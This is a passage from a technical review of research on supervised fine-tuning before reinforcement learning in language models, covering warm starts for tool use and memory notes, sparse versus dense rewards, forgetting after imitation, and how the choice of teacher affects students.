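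Demonstrations solved the problem only when they showed the missing strategy. Models trained on two existing datasets of tool-assisted solutions, most with just one or two calls, did no better after RL than the direct-RL model. A third dataset had 45,000 correct solutions written by GPT-OSS-20B and included many more long chains of tool calls. The model trained on it kept using the tool heavily throughout RL and scored higher than all the others.

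These three datasets came from different sources, so they differed in more than tool use. A second experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They ran SFT on subsets of the third dataset, chosen by the number of tool calls per solution, and followed each with the same RL. The 4,000 solutions with at least nine calls gave the best final accuracy, followed by the full 45,000, the 37,000 with at most five calls, and the 22,000 with at most one. The smallest set did best because it showed the right behavior most consistently, although solutions with many calls may also come from harder problems.

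The warm start looked harmful until RL had run. These are the scores for the final recipe, which used the 4,000 solutions:

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 72.7 | 48.1 |
| After SFT, with tools | 54.6 | 43.3 |
| After SFT then RL, with tools | 85.0 | 73.3 |

This warm start would have been rejected if judged by its score straight after SFT. Policy entropy also stayed higher during RL after a warm start on the third dataset than during direct RL. Dong and colleagues saw the opposite, a narrowing after SFT on a teacher's correct answers, so SFT does not always reduce variety during RL.

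In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a memory tool. They trained Qwen3-8B, post-trained judging by its name, to answer questions about whole books of up to 2.5 million tokens. Its context window held at most about 20,000 tokens. The model could search the book and save notes, and when the window filled up, it restarted with only the question, the instructions and its notes.

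Much stronger models lacked this habit too. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in 337 test runs. The researchers required a note before each restart and new work between notes, and none of 12,000 trial runs by GLM-5.3, a large open model, contained notes that met these rules. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% in this setup but 56.7% when it could read the book directly, up to its window limit. Missing notes only partly explain the lower score, because GPT-5.5 also gave its answer in the required form in just 21.4% of runs. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3% without good notes, so a strong enough model may not need the strategy.

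For the warm start, GLM-5.3 answered questions in the same setup. The researchers kept mainly the correct runs and had GLM-5.3 go back and insert notes at suitable points. SFT on about 6,000 of these runs made Qwen3-8B restart from its notes more than four times as often, but barely changed its accuracy at the start of RL. When RL was run without SFT, restarts fell to nearly zero within 20 steps and never recovered. After SFT, restarts first fell as RL removed the excess, then slowly rose.

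| Training from Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT | 42.4 |
| Direct RL | 57.5 |
| SFT then RL | 66.3 |

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues argue that direct RL had nothing to reinforce because it rarely sampled good note-taking. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. About 6% of Qwen3-8B's runs already contained valid notes, so about 63% of the researchers' 16-run groups would include at least one such run, and the reward included a bonus for valid notes. More likely, the notes followed the rules but weren't very useful, so runs that relied on them did worse than runs that finished within a single window.

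An untrained Qwen3-8B scored about 33% in a similar setup, so direct RL added roughly 25 points while teaching the model to avoid restarting. The warm start added almost nine more points. It took about 25 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for RL, not counting GLM-5.3's work on the demonstrations. A warm start is worthwhile when the model lacks a strategy that a teacher can demonstrate.

### When success is rare or absent

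In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied the starting success rate of a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a single AIME problem. They used SFT to train one copy on the correct solution, trained another to make that solution less likely, and left a third unchanged. They then ran RL with either a sparse reward, which counted only the right answer, or a dense reward, which also gave partial credit. For the partial credit, another model checked for five steps of the solution, and later steps earned more.

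| Success rate before RL | After RL, sparse reward | After RL, dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| 26.6% (raised by SFT) | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| 3.9% (unchanged) | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| 0% (suppressed) | 0% | 0% |

With the sparse reward, RL succeeded after SFT and nearly failed without it. With the dense reward, SFT was unnecessary because the unchanged model could earn some reward for a partly correct solution. But writing a dense reward requires knowing the solution's steps, and the researchers wrote this one for a single problem. They also tested the model on the same problem they trained it on, so the experiment shows whether RL can find a solution, but not whether the model gets better at mathematics.

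Partial credit did not restore the suppressed model's performance. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the score for answering 118 when the correct answer was 117. The model may have learned most of the solution and then kept giving answers that were close but wrong.

A second task comes closer to testing missing knowledge. Clay and colleagues measured how often a model produced a particular film quotation word for word in 10,000 samples. Qwen3-8B never did, either before or after RL with either reward. SFT that included the quotation raised the rate to 42.8%, and RL then raised it to 100%. They do not clearly say whether each model in this task was base or post-trained, but SFT should help both in the same way, by teaching the model a fact that RL can't reinforce while the model never outputs it.

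The paper concludes that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with vanishingly small starting probability, but the quotation results support a weaker claim. Partial credit for similar wording raised Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 48.8%, compared with 10% under the sparse reward. It raised Qwen2-1.5B from 0.3% to only 7%, and had no effect where the measured starting rate was zero.

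The starting success rate alone doesn't determine whether RL will work. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the quotation and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward, after about 40 steps with no visible progress. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 3.9% on the math problem and stalled near 10%. At either starting rate, about a quarter of groups of eight samples would have provided a signal. A short fixed phrase is presumably easier to reinforce from a few successes than a chain of reasoning that can go wrong in many places.

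### How much fine-tuning is enough

If SFT is needed only to make success possible, a developer could stop it as soon as RL can take over. Yuan and Xie (2026) looked for that point on Sudoku in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and had it give one move at a time without writing any reasoning. It earned a reward only for completing the puzzle. They saved checkpoints at 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the SFT run and started a fresh RL run from each.

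When RL started from the checkpoint 21% of the way through SFT, the reward stayed at zero throughout. From the 43% checkpoint, the outcome depended on the prompt. RL began to work when the prompt showed the current board, but the reward still stayed at zero when the prompt gave only the starting board and a list of moves, so that the model had to work out the current position itself. Even after the full SFT, which was more than twice as long, the model with only the starting board and moves never reached the level that the model with the current board had reached from the 43% checkpoint.

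The right amount of SFT therefore depends on the task and the prompt, and the 43% figure applies only to this experiment. The ban on written reasoning also matters. Yuan and Xie note that when the model can reason step by step, it often works out future positions as it reasons, so it might then need less SFT.

Their results on other puzzles show that the success rate after SFT can be a poor predictor of success after RL. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the same model solved 0.5% of puzzles after SFT with the list of moves and 0.2% after SFT with the current board. After RL, it solved 1.0% with the list of moves and 89.7% with the current board. Yuan and Xie attribute the difference to generalization. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so a model that sees the position can apply what it learned from one success to all of them. The learning-signal formula can't capture this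 because it counts useful groups without measuring how well the learning from each one generalizes.

In another experiment, they removed SFT and replaced the usual reward with the true value of each move, which a program can calculate for these puzzles. When shown the current board, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct then solved 83.4% of Sudoku puzzles, close to the 86.0% it reached with SFT and the sparse reward. Like the partial credit in Clay and colleagues' experiment, detailed feedback provided most of the benefit of a warm start, but few real tasks have a program that can calculate the value of every step.

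### Stronger models gain less

If a warm start helps mainly by making success less rare, it should help strong models less. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found roughly this pattern in four vision-language models. They drew the SFT and RL data from the same sources, about 50,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 for RL. They ran both GRPO and DAPO, a variant that replaces groups whose responses all succeed or all fail with newly sampled ones. The scores are averages over four tests of mathematical reasoning about images.

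| Model | Before training | Direct GRPO | SFT then GRPO | Gain from SFT, GRPO | Gain from SFT, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 31.4 | 34.7 | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 45.7 | 50.2 | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 47.8 | 51.2 | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 54.2 | 55.2 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

With DAPO, the benefit of SFT shrinks with each stronger model and disappears for the strongest. With GRPO, the benefit is about the same for the first three models and smaller for the fourth. The setup description gives only these short model names, so it is unclear whether the checkpoints were base models or instruction-tuned.

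Yu, He and colleagues attribute the pattern to how many groups provide a training signal. The 2B model's gain of only 1.1 points from direct GRPO fits that explanation. The DAPO results fit it less well. DAPO already replaces groups that provide no signal, so SFT should matter less, yet the weakest model gained more than twice as much from SFT under DAPO as under GRPO. SFT probably also taught that model ways of reasoning it lacked.

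The choice of teachers may also explain the decline. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 32-billion-parameter relative generated the demonstrations, so the strongest student was trained partly on its own solutions. It may have gained little because the demonstrations contained little that was new to it. If so, the benefit shrank because the gap between teacher and student was smaller, and a better teacher might have restored some of it.

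A model's general strength is only a rough guide to its success rate on a particular task. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 could solve most AIME problems before Zhang, He and colleagues began training it, but it still needed demonstrations to learn to work through problems with code.

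## Why imitation can lower a strong model's scores

In ASTER, a warm start on correct solutions lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's score on AIME 2025 by about 18 points, though RL then more than made up the loss. After a drop like this, SFT may have erased part of the model's ability, which a developer would have to reteach. It may instead have left the ability intact but moved the model to a style of reasoning that it handles badly, in which case a little extra training might restore the earlier style. Or the training may have been poorly run, with too high a learning rate or too few passes over the data, and better settings might prevent the loss.

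### Chat answers that lower mathematics scores

A 2026 study of off-model SFT separated the effect of a teacher's writing from that of new subject matter. The researchers trained students on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat prompts, then tested them on tasks largely unrelated to those prompts. The students included Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, among them the post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Most of the training used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

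The students mostly kept their scores on IF-Eval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, though the loss varied widely between student-teacher pairs. A model answers an MMLU question with a single token, whereas the mathematics tests need long chains of reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

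Imitating a weaker model may lower a student's scores further, but it can't be the whole cause of the drop. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than the Qwen students, also lowered the students' scores. When the researchers plotted each student's drop in score against the gap in ability between teacher and student, the fitted line predicted a substantial drop even with no gap. Most of that relationship came from Llama models, and without them the correlation fell to 0.389.

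The perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that text to which the student assigns very low probability causes erratic changes to its weights. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had higher perplexity than the chat answers, but training students on them did much less harm.

A model can score worse after SFT and still have its original ability. The researchers trained a student on an even mix of its own answers and a teacher's, with prompts labeled "mode A" for the student's answers and "mode B" for the teacher's. Afterwards the student did as well as before in mode A and worse only in mode B. If SFT had acted like random noise in the weights, the student would have done worse in both modes.

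The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that SFT forces the student to reason in an unfamiliar style. They use "style" to mean a model's habits of phrasing, ordering, checking and breaking down problems. Qwen models, for example, used LaTeX and Markdown to format mathematics until they were trained on answers from Llama-8B, which rarely uses either in chat. Earlier RL had rewarded Qwen for reasoning in its own style, so it had little practice in Llama's.

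The best evidence that the students kept most of the ability they needed is how easily their scores came back. Most students trained on Llama-8B's answers quickly regained their original mathematics scores after a small amount of SFT on chat answers they had written before that training. A few chat answers can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the ability must have still been there. Starting a student's response with some text from its original model also helped. When responses began with Qwen's text, a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers improved much faster than Llama models did.

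The number lists also support the style explanation, since they contain no reasoning to imitate. An experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B supports it too. The researchers trained both models on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then switched reasoning on for the tests. The losses were smaller, presumably because SFT had never trained the reasoning.

The fifth piece of evidence is mixed. During training, the researchers put ten of Llama-8B's answers in the prompt, so that the student would imitate Llama's style when it saw such examples and be less likely to adopt it everywhere. They removed the examples for the tests. The method reduced the damage to Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Examples written by Qwen-30B never helped, so the protection depended on the examples being in the teacher's own style.

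A change of tone isn't enough to cause the damage. The researchers had models write like pirates, then trained each model on its own answers without the pirate instruction. Although the answers were unlike the models' normal output, scores fell little except on IF-Eval, which penalizes some features of pirate speech.

Each test had only 200 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. That is precise enough to establish the large mathematics losses but not to rule out small ones on MMLU and IF-Eval. The recovery experiments all used Llama-8B as the teacher, so it is unclear whether students of Claude or GPT-5.5 would recover as easily. Some damage also persisted. On olympiad problems, Qwen-30B still trailed its original version at 64 attempts, the most allowed, although the gap narrowed as attempts increased. In repeat runs that trained all the weights instead of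 using LoRA, Qwen recovered completely after SFT on its earlier answers, but Llama-70B did not.

### Distance from the starting model

A more general account comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They propose that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point, whichever method moves it. They measure the distance on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

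Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\pi$ is the trained model. A developer can track this quantity during training without testing any of the model's older abilities.

The researchers trained the post-trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and RL. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o the science ones. RL left the scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. SFT lowered those scores as the new skill improved, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain in the skill came with a large drop on the benchmarks. A curve based only on the model's distance from the original accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

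The researchers tested the idea more strictly on an image network small enough to run hundreds of experiments. The network had learned to sort pictures of clothing, and the new task was to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many different ways. Its distance from its original behavior accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. The researchers then calculated the correct answers closest to that original behavior. SFT on those answers caused less forgetting than RL, which suggests that the choice of demonstrations causes the forgetting, rather than imitation itself.

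A small example shows why RL tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style with probability 0.24, correctly in a teacher's style with probability 0.01, and wrongly with probability 0.75. If RL rewards only correctness, it can scale up both correct answers equally, to 0.96 and 0.04. The resulting model's KL divergence from the starting model is log 4, or 1.39. SFT on the teacher's answer moves all the probability to the option that started at 0.01, for a divergence of log 100, or 4.61. Both models now always answer correctly, but SFT's divergence is over three times as large. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest policy that is always correct. Their proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from their measure of forgetting, though in the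 image experiments that direction predicted forgetting almost as well.

To test whether lower benchmark scores might reflect only a change in how the model formats its answers, they also compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. SFT had clearly changed more than answer formatting. But a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability, and this comparison doesn't show whether a little retraining would restore the old scores.

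Riemer, Miehling and colleagues at IBM found that fine-tuning on a small dataset can lower a post-trained model's general benchmark scores (*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2025). They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 Instruct models on five narrow writing tasks, such as composing headlines and simplifying text, with 1,000 examples per task. The added weights amounted to less than 0.5% of each model's size, yet the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 14.4 for the 3-billion, 17.1 for the 7-billion and 20.9 for the 14-billion. The largest model finished at about 47, slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score of 48 before fine-tuning.

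Their remedy is to add a KL penalty to the SFT loss, like the one in DeepSeek's version of GRPO, and to mix in ordinary web text, on which the model is trained to predict the next token as in pretraining. Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so the researchers used a public collection instead. The table gives averages over the four model sizes, with one web passage per training example where web text was used. The gain is on a 100-point measure of similarity to the reference answers.

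| Added to SFT | Fall in general score | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Web text and KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Web text and KL penalty, weight 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The weaker penalty with web text removed about four fifths of the loss without hurting performance on the new task. The stronger one removed all of the loss but also some of the gain on the new task. With LoRA, the penalty adds little computation, while this amount of web text doubles the training compute. The penalty's success fits the distance account. It is harder to explain by style alone why web text helps, because web pages contain none of Qwen's own reasoning.

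Distance predicts forgetting less reliably when two SFT runs are compared. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting in two small post-trained models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. RL moved the models least and caused the least forgetting, as the theory predicts. But when the Llama model was trained on MMLU questions, SFT on a larger Llama's answers moved it further than SFT on its own correct answers (48 against 39) and lowered its scores on other tests less (28.9 points against 34.6). SFT on the Qwen model's own answers to an arithmetic game moved it about 300 times as far as SFT on its own MMLU answers, yet the losses were 19.5 and 14.0 points respectively.

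### Mild and aggressive training

Several experiments suggest that the training settings matter as much as the demonstrations, though the style and distance accounts can make the damage look like an unavoidable result of the demonstrations alone. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model, on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, once with mild settings and once with deliberately aggressive ones. The aggressive run made five passes over the data with a high learning rate (0.0005) and a large LoRA adapter. Nie measured what the model had retained using part of MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

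| Training from Qwen3-0.6B-Base | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | Drift (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 9.6 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 10.9 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| RL | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 | 11.0 |

Mild SFT raised the GSM8K score by more than six points with almost no forgetting, while aggressive SFT lowered every score, including the one for the task it trained on. A drop on the training task is a useful warning sign, because successful specialization would raise that score even if the model forgot other skills.

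The last three rows had nearly identical drift but very different losses, which is hard to explain by distance alone. However, Nie used the words in sampled responses to measure drift, while *RL's Razor* used KL divergence, so the two results don't directly conflict. Nie's study also covered only one training task and one model, a base model with no earlier post-training to damage.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, make the same case with larger models. They reran experiments in which other researchers had reported severe forgetting, including a tool-use task on a post-trained Qwen2.5-7B and MMLU training on a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. On tool use, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the final score was 1.03 points below the best, but general benchmarks finished 9.27 points higher. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so a difference of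 1.03 points is about one question. On MMLU, gentler SFT learned more than the original SFT baseline, matched GRPO, and caused essentially no forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues add the change in the new-task score to the change in the average score on older tasks, then pick the settings with the highest sum, rather than judging by the new-task score alone. With settings chosen this way, SFT was competitive with self-distillation, which bears on the dispute over whether on-policy data protects older abilities. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting under the wrong ones.

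Lowering the learning rate hasn't always reduced forgetting without also lowering the new-task score. When Chen, Razin and colleagues reduced it tenfold in one comparison, the model forgot less but no longer reached the same score on the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two. The experiments in *RL's Razor* covered five learning rates and four batch sizes, and RL still kept more of the older abilities than supervised fine-tuning did at equal new-task scores. Careful tuning can remove much of the damage in some tasks, but these results don't show that it always can.

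### Scores that dip and recover

With long worked solutions, a developer can make the opposite mistake and stop too early. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions. With 8,000 solutions, the average score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three mathematics tests fell from 50% to 45%. With 16,000, the score was well above its starting level, and with 32,000 it reached 66%. A developer who tried only the smallest dataset would have concluded that R1's solutions harm this model.

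Smaller models needed more data or never recovered. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct needed 32,000 solutions to slightly exceed its original score. Gemma-3-1B started at 24%, lost about three quarters of that score after 8,000 solutions, and was still at only 15% after 220,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B started at 14% and finished at 11%.

Luo and colleagues think the student models copy the look of long reasoning before they learn to use it. Training Qwen models on 8,000 solutions raised the share of responses in which the model reconsidered earlier work from under 5% to about 75%. For the two model sizes the researchers describe, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Extra steps add opportunities for error. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake, it completes a 10-step solution correctly 90% of the time but a 60-step one only 55%.

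To check this without the complications of real mathematics problems, Luo and colleagues tested the models on arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy dropped by 30% and its average response grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. With more training data, accuracy recovered and sample responses showed more purposeful checking. The models were trained with Llama-Factory, one of the tools in which Limozin and colleagues found bugs, so faulty software may have made the drop larger.

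Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found a similar pattern within a single training run. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and other base models on about 20,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly in mathematics but had gained little on some other tests and had got worse on IF-Eval. After eight passes, it was above its starting level on all of these. GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and IF-Eval from 64.2% to 68.9%.

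Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions worked better than training once on a larger set. With the number of updates and the batch size held equal, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Response length indicated how far learning had progressed. Responses grew quickly at first, were often longest when scores were lowest, and then shortened as scores recovered. Clear signs of overtraining appeared mainly in a run with 16 passes and a learning rate that was doubled and kept constant. In that run, scores fell on most tests and responses began to lengthen again.

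Scores recovered only when the data was good and the model was capable enough. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on coding problems from 37.5% to 20.4%, with little or no recovery later. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained little or got worse on the good data, even late in training. Ren and colleagues chose base models to separate learning something new from keeping what post-training had taught. Their results therefore can't show that a post-trained model would regain its earlier behavior, although *Through the Valley* found the same dip and recovery in post-trained models' mathematics scores.

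The advice to train longer also seems to conflict with the advice to train more gently. Ren and colleagues found that one pass at a lower learning rate made the weak results outside mathematics worse. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Joshi and colleagues mostly taught short answers and tool calls, which a model can learn with small changes. To learn to write long solutions, a model must change how it reasons throughout, and a gentle run may leave it halfway between its old method and the new one.

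### Which explanation fits which loss

Lost ability is the weakest explanation for the off-model results, because the students recovered after training that taught them no mathematics, and a label in the prompt could switch the drop in scores on or off. Recovery alone can't show whether the drop came from a change in style or from the model's distance from its starting point, because training a model on its own earlier answers also reduces that distance. The number-list results favour style, since a model trained on the lists has changed its behaviour on a task that involves no reasoning.

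Style could also explain the losses of Qwen3-4B in MENLO and of Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions, because both sets of demonstrations left out the reasoning that the students relied on. But it can't explain why the models in *Retaining by Doing* forgot so much after SFT on their own correct answers. Training settings are a more likely cause. The researchers trained the two smallest models at 20 times the learning rate of the larger ones, and Joshi and colleagues removed the forgetting in one of the larger models' SFT runs by changing the settings. The IBM losses may have a similar cause. The IBM researchers chose one learning rate from early runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four sizes, and the loss grew with model size. They didn't report whether a lower rate would have worked as well as their remedy.

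Undertraining is a more plausible cause of losses when models train on long reasoning traces. The steep losses in *RL's Razor* came after one or two passes over R1's mathematics solutions, about when Ren and colleagues saw their base models dip. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports another likely case, in which SFT on LIMO, a small set of reasoning examples, lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's results in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. The largest falls were 12.0% in engineering and 5.7% in physics, compared with 0.1% in business. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also lost most in engineering, chemistry and physics. These subjects involve many calculations, so a half-learned way of reasoning would do the most harm there. Nobody has yet tested whether longer training would reverse either set of losses.

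ASTER's scores may have dropped because the model was undertrained or because the style was unfamiliar, and these may be the same problem at different stages. A student that has just adopted a teacher's way of reasoning does it badly at first, and can improve with more practice through further SFT or through RL, as happened in ASTER. More practice won't help if the demonstrations themselves are poor, which is probably why the vision-language models trained on defective reasoning traces did so badly. Lasting damage seems most likely in the smallest models, which never regained their original scores even after training on 220,000 solutions, and in Llama-70B, which stayed impaired after retraining on its own answers.

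## Which teacher, and which mixture of teachers

Advocates of supervised fine-tuning before RL can blame many of the bad results on the choice of teacher. Together AI's models stalled under RL after a warm start on Claude traces, and training on chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 lowered student models' mathematics scores, but demonstrations from another teacher might have helped.

People mean at least four things by teacher quality: the teacher's own benchmark score, the correctness of the answers kept for training, how closely the teacher's writing resembles the student's, and the variety and difficulty of the training set as a whole. Teachers often do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. For example, a frontier model can write correct solutions in a style the student handles badly, while a model closely related to the student can write solutions in a familiar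 style to problems the student already solves.

### The teacher's own score

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning demonstrations. In each experiment, they fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 31,600 examples. The student was already post-trained but had not learned long reasoning. To compare teachers, they had three models answer the same questions with the same sampling settings. The scores are averages over eight tests of mathematics, coding and science.

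| Teacher | Student trained on coding questions | Student trained on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ-32B was the better teacher overall, although R1 outscores it by 8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance-exam problems. But among students trained on mathematics questions, R1's scored higher on coding than QwQ-32B's, 14.9 to 10.9. Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the only teacher for their final set of 1.2 million examples.

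Two studies of agents found larger reversals. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 command-line traces from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at command-line tasks, but its student averaged 11.9% on three agent benchmarks. Students of the other four, all open GLM and Kimi models, averaged 16.5% to 18.6%. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly, with 8,100 successful traces per teacher from a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best solver but the worst teacher for both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The best teacher for both was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was the worst solver.

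Other experiments favour the stronger teacher. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), GPT-5's traces raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 34.1% to 39.8% on visual reasoning, compared with 37.6% for traces from a large open Qwen model. The researchers evaluated each student only once, on a tenth of the test questions. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reverses the OpenThoughts ranking on questions from the OpenThoughts dataset. Its students scored 62.7% on AIME 2024 with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 67.7% with the original R1 and 73.5% with R1's stronger May 2025 release. The Klear-Reasoner model starts from Qwen3-8B-Base, so which teacher is better may depend on the student.

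Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested this on a larger scale. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions, with three runs per pairing. The rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its students' scores averaged only 0.23. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3 and raised Qwen3-14B-Base to 66.7, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 87.3 and raised the same student to 76.8. A low score didn't reliably identify a bad teacher either. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five students, but Magistral-Small, which scored slightly lower, was about average for most of them.

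### Correct answers

A developer could ignore the teacher's score and keep the answers that pass a check. Guha and colleagues tried this by generating twice as many answers as they needed, filtering them in various ways and training on the same number each time. For mathematics, training on answers verified by a GPT model gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for a random selection. No filter improved results enough to justify discarding data. Yang and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.33 between the share of correct solutions and the students' scores.

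One possible reason is that a correctness filter also removes hard problems, which the teacher most often gets wrong. *Klear-Reasoner* provides some evidence for this. Training only on correct solutions to easy problems gave 45.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.2% for a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. For hard problems, the mixture did slightly better, with 47.3% compared with 45.6%. On AIME 2025, both differences were less than a point, so the pattern may be partly chance.

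For coding agents, results conflict on whether checking the teacher's traces helps. In *CLI-Universe* (2026), Qwen3-32B reached 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, after SFT on 6,000 successful traces. Adding 4,000 failed or unfinished traces lowered the score to 28.2%. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from checking. Its teacher changes a project, describes the change, then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. The researchers measured how many of the original changed lines reappeared. Students trained on traces that reproduced none of these lines did about as well as those trained on traces that reproduced all of them.

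The two studies' results may differ because even an unsuccessful edit can show a model how to search a project and turn a request into code. Shen and colleagues suggest that correctness may begin to matter once a model has learned those skills. If so, filtering for correctness would help a heavily post-trained student more than a weak one.

Demonstrations don't need to be complete. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut out the middle of the teacher's reasoning, removing about 20% of the tokens. The average score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, rose from 73.5 to 75.2 on three tests, and two base models also gained one to two points.

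### Closeness to the student

*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) shows that training on correct solutions can harm a post-trained student. SFT on a teacher's correct science solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's performance on GPQA-Diamond by 5.11%, while SFT on solutions that the teacher and student wrote together raised it by 2.72%. Asking the teacher to copy the style of the student's final answers did not prevent severe forgetting, perhaps because a prompt has little control over the style of long reasoning.

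*TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's final answers but varies the reasoning. Replacing the teacher's reasoning with reasoning in the style of the student's model family added 3.7 points on HumanEval+ and 7.1 on MBPP+, two tests of short programs. In another comparison, with answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, the student scored about 59% and 60% with family-style reasoning but only 4% and 7% with reasoning that another model wrote in a generic style. Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the generic reasoning often restated the answer without deriving it.

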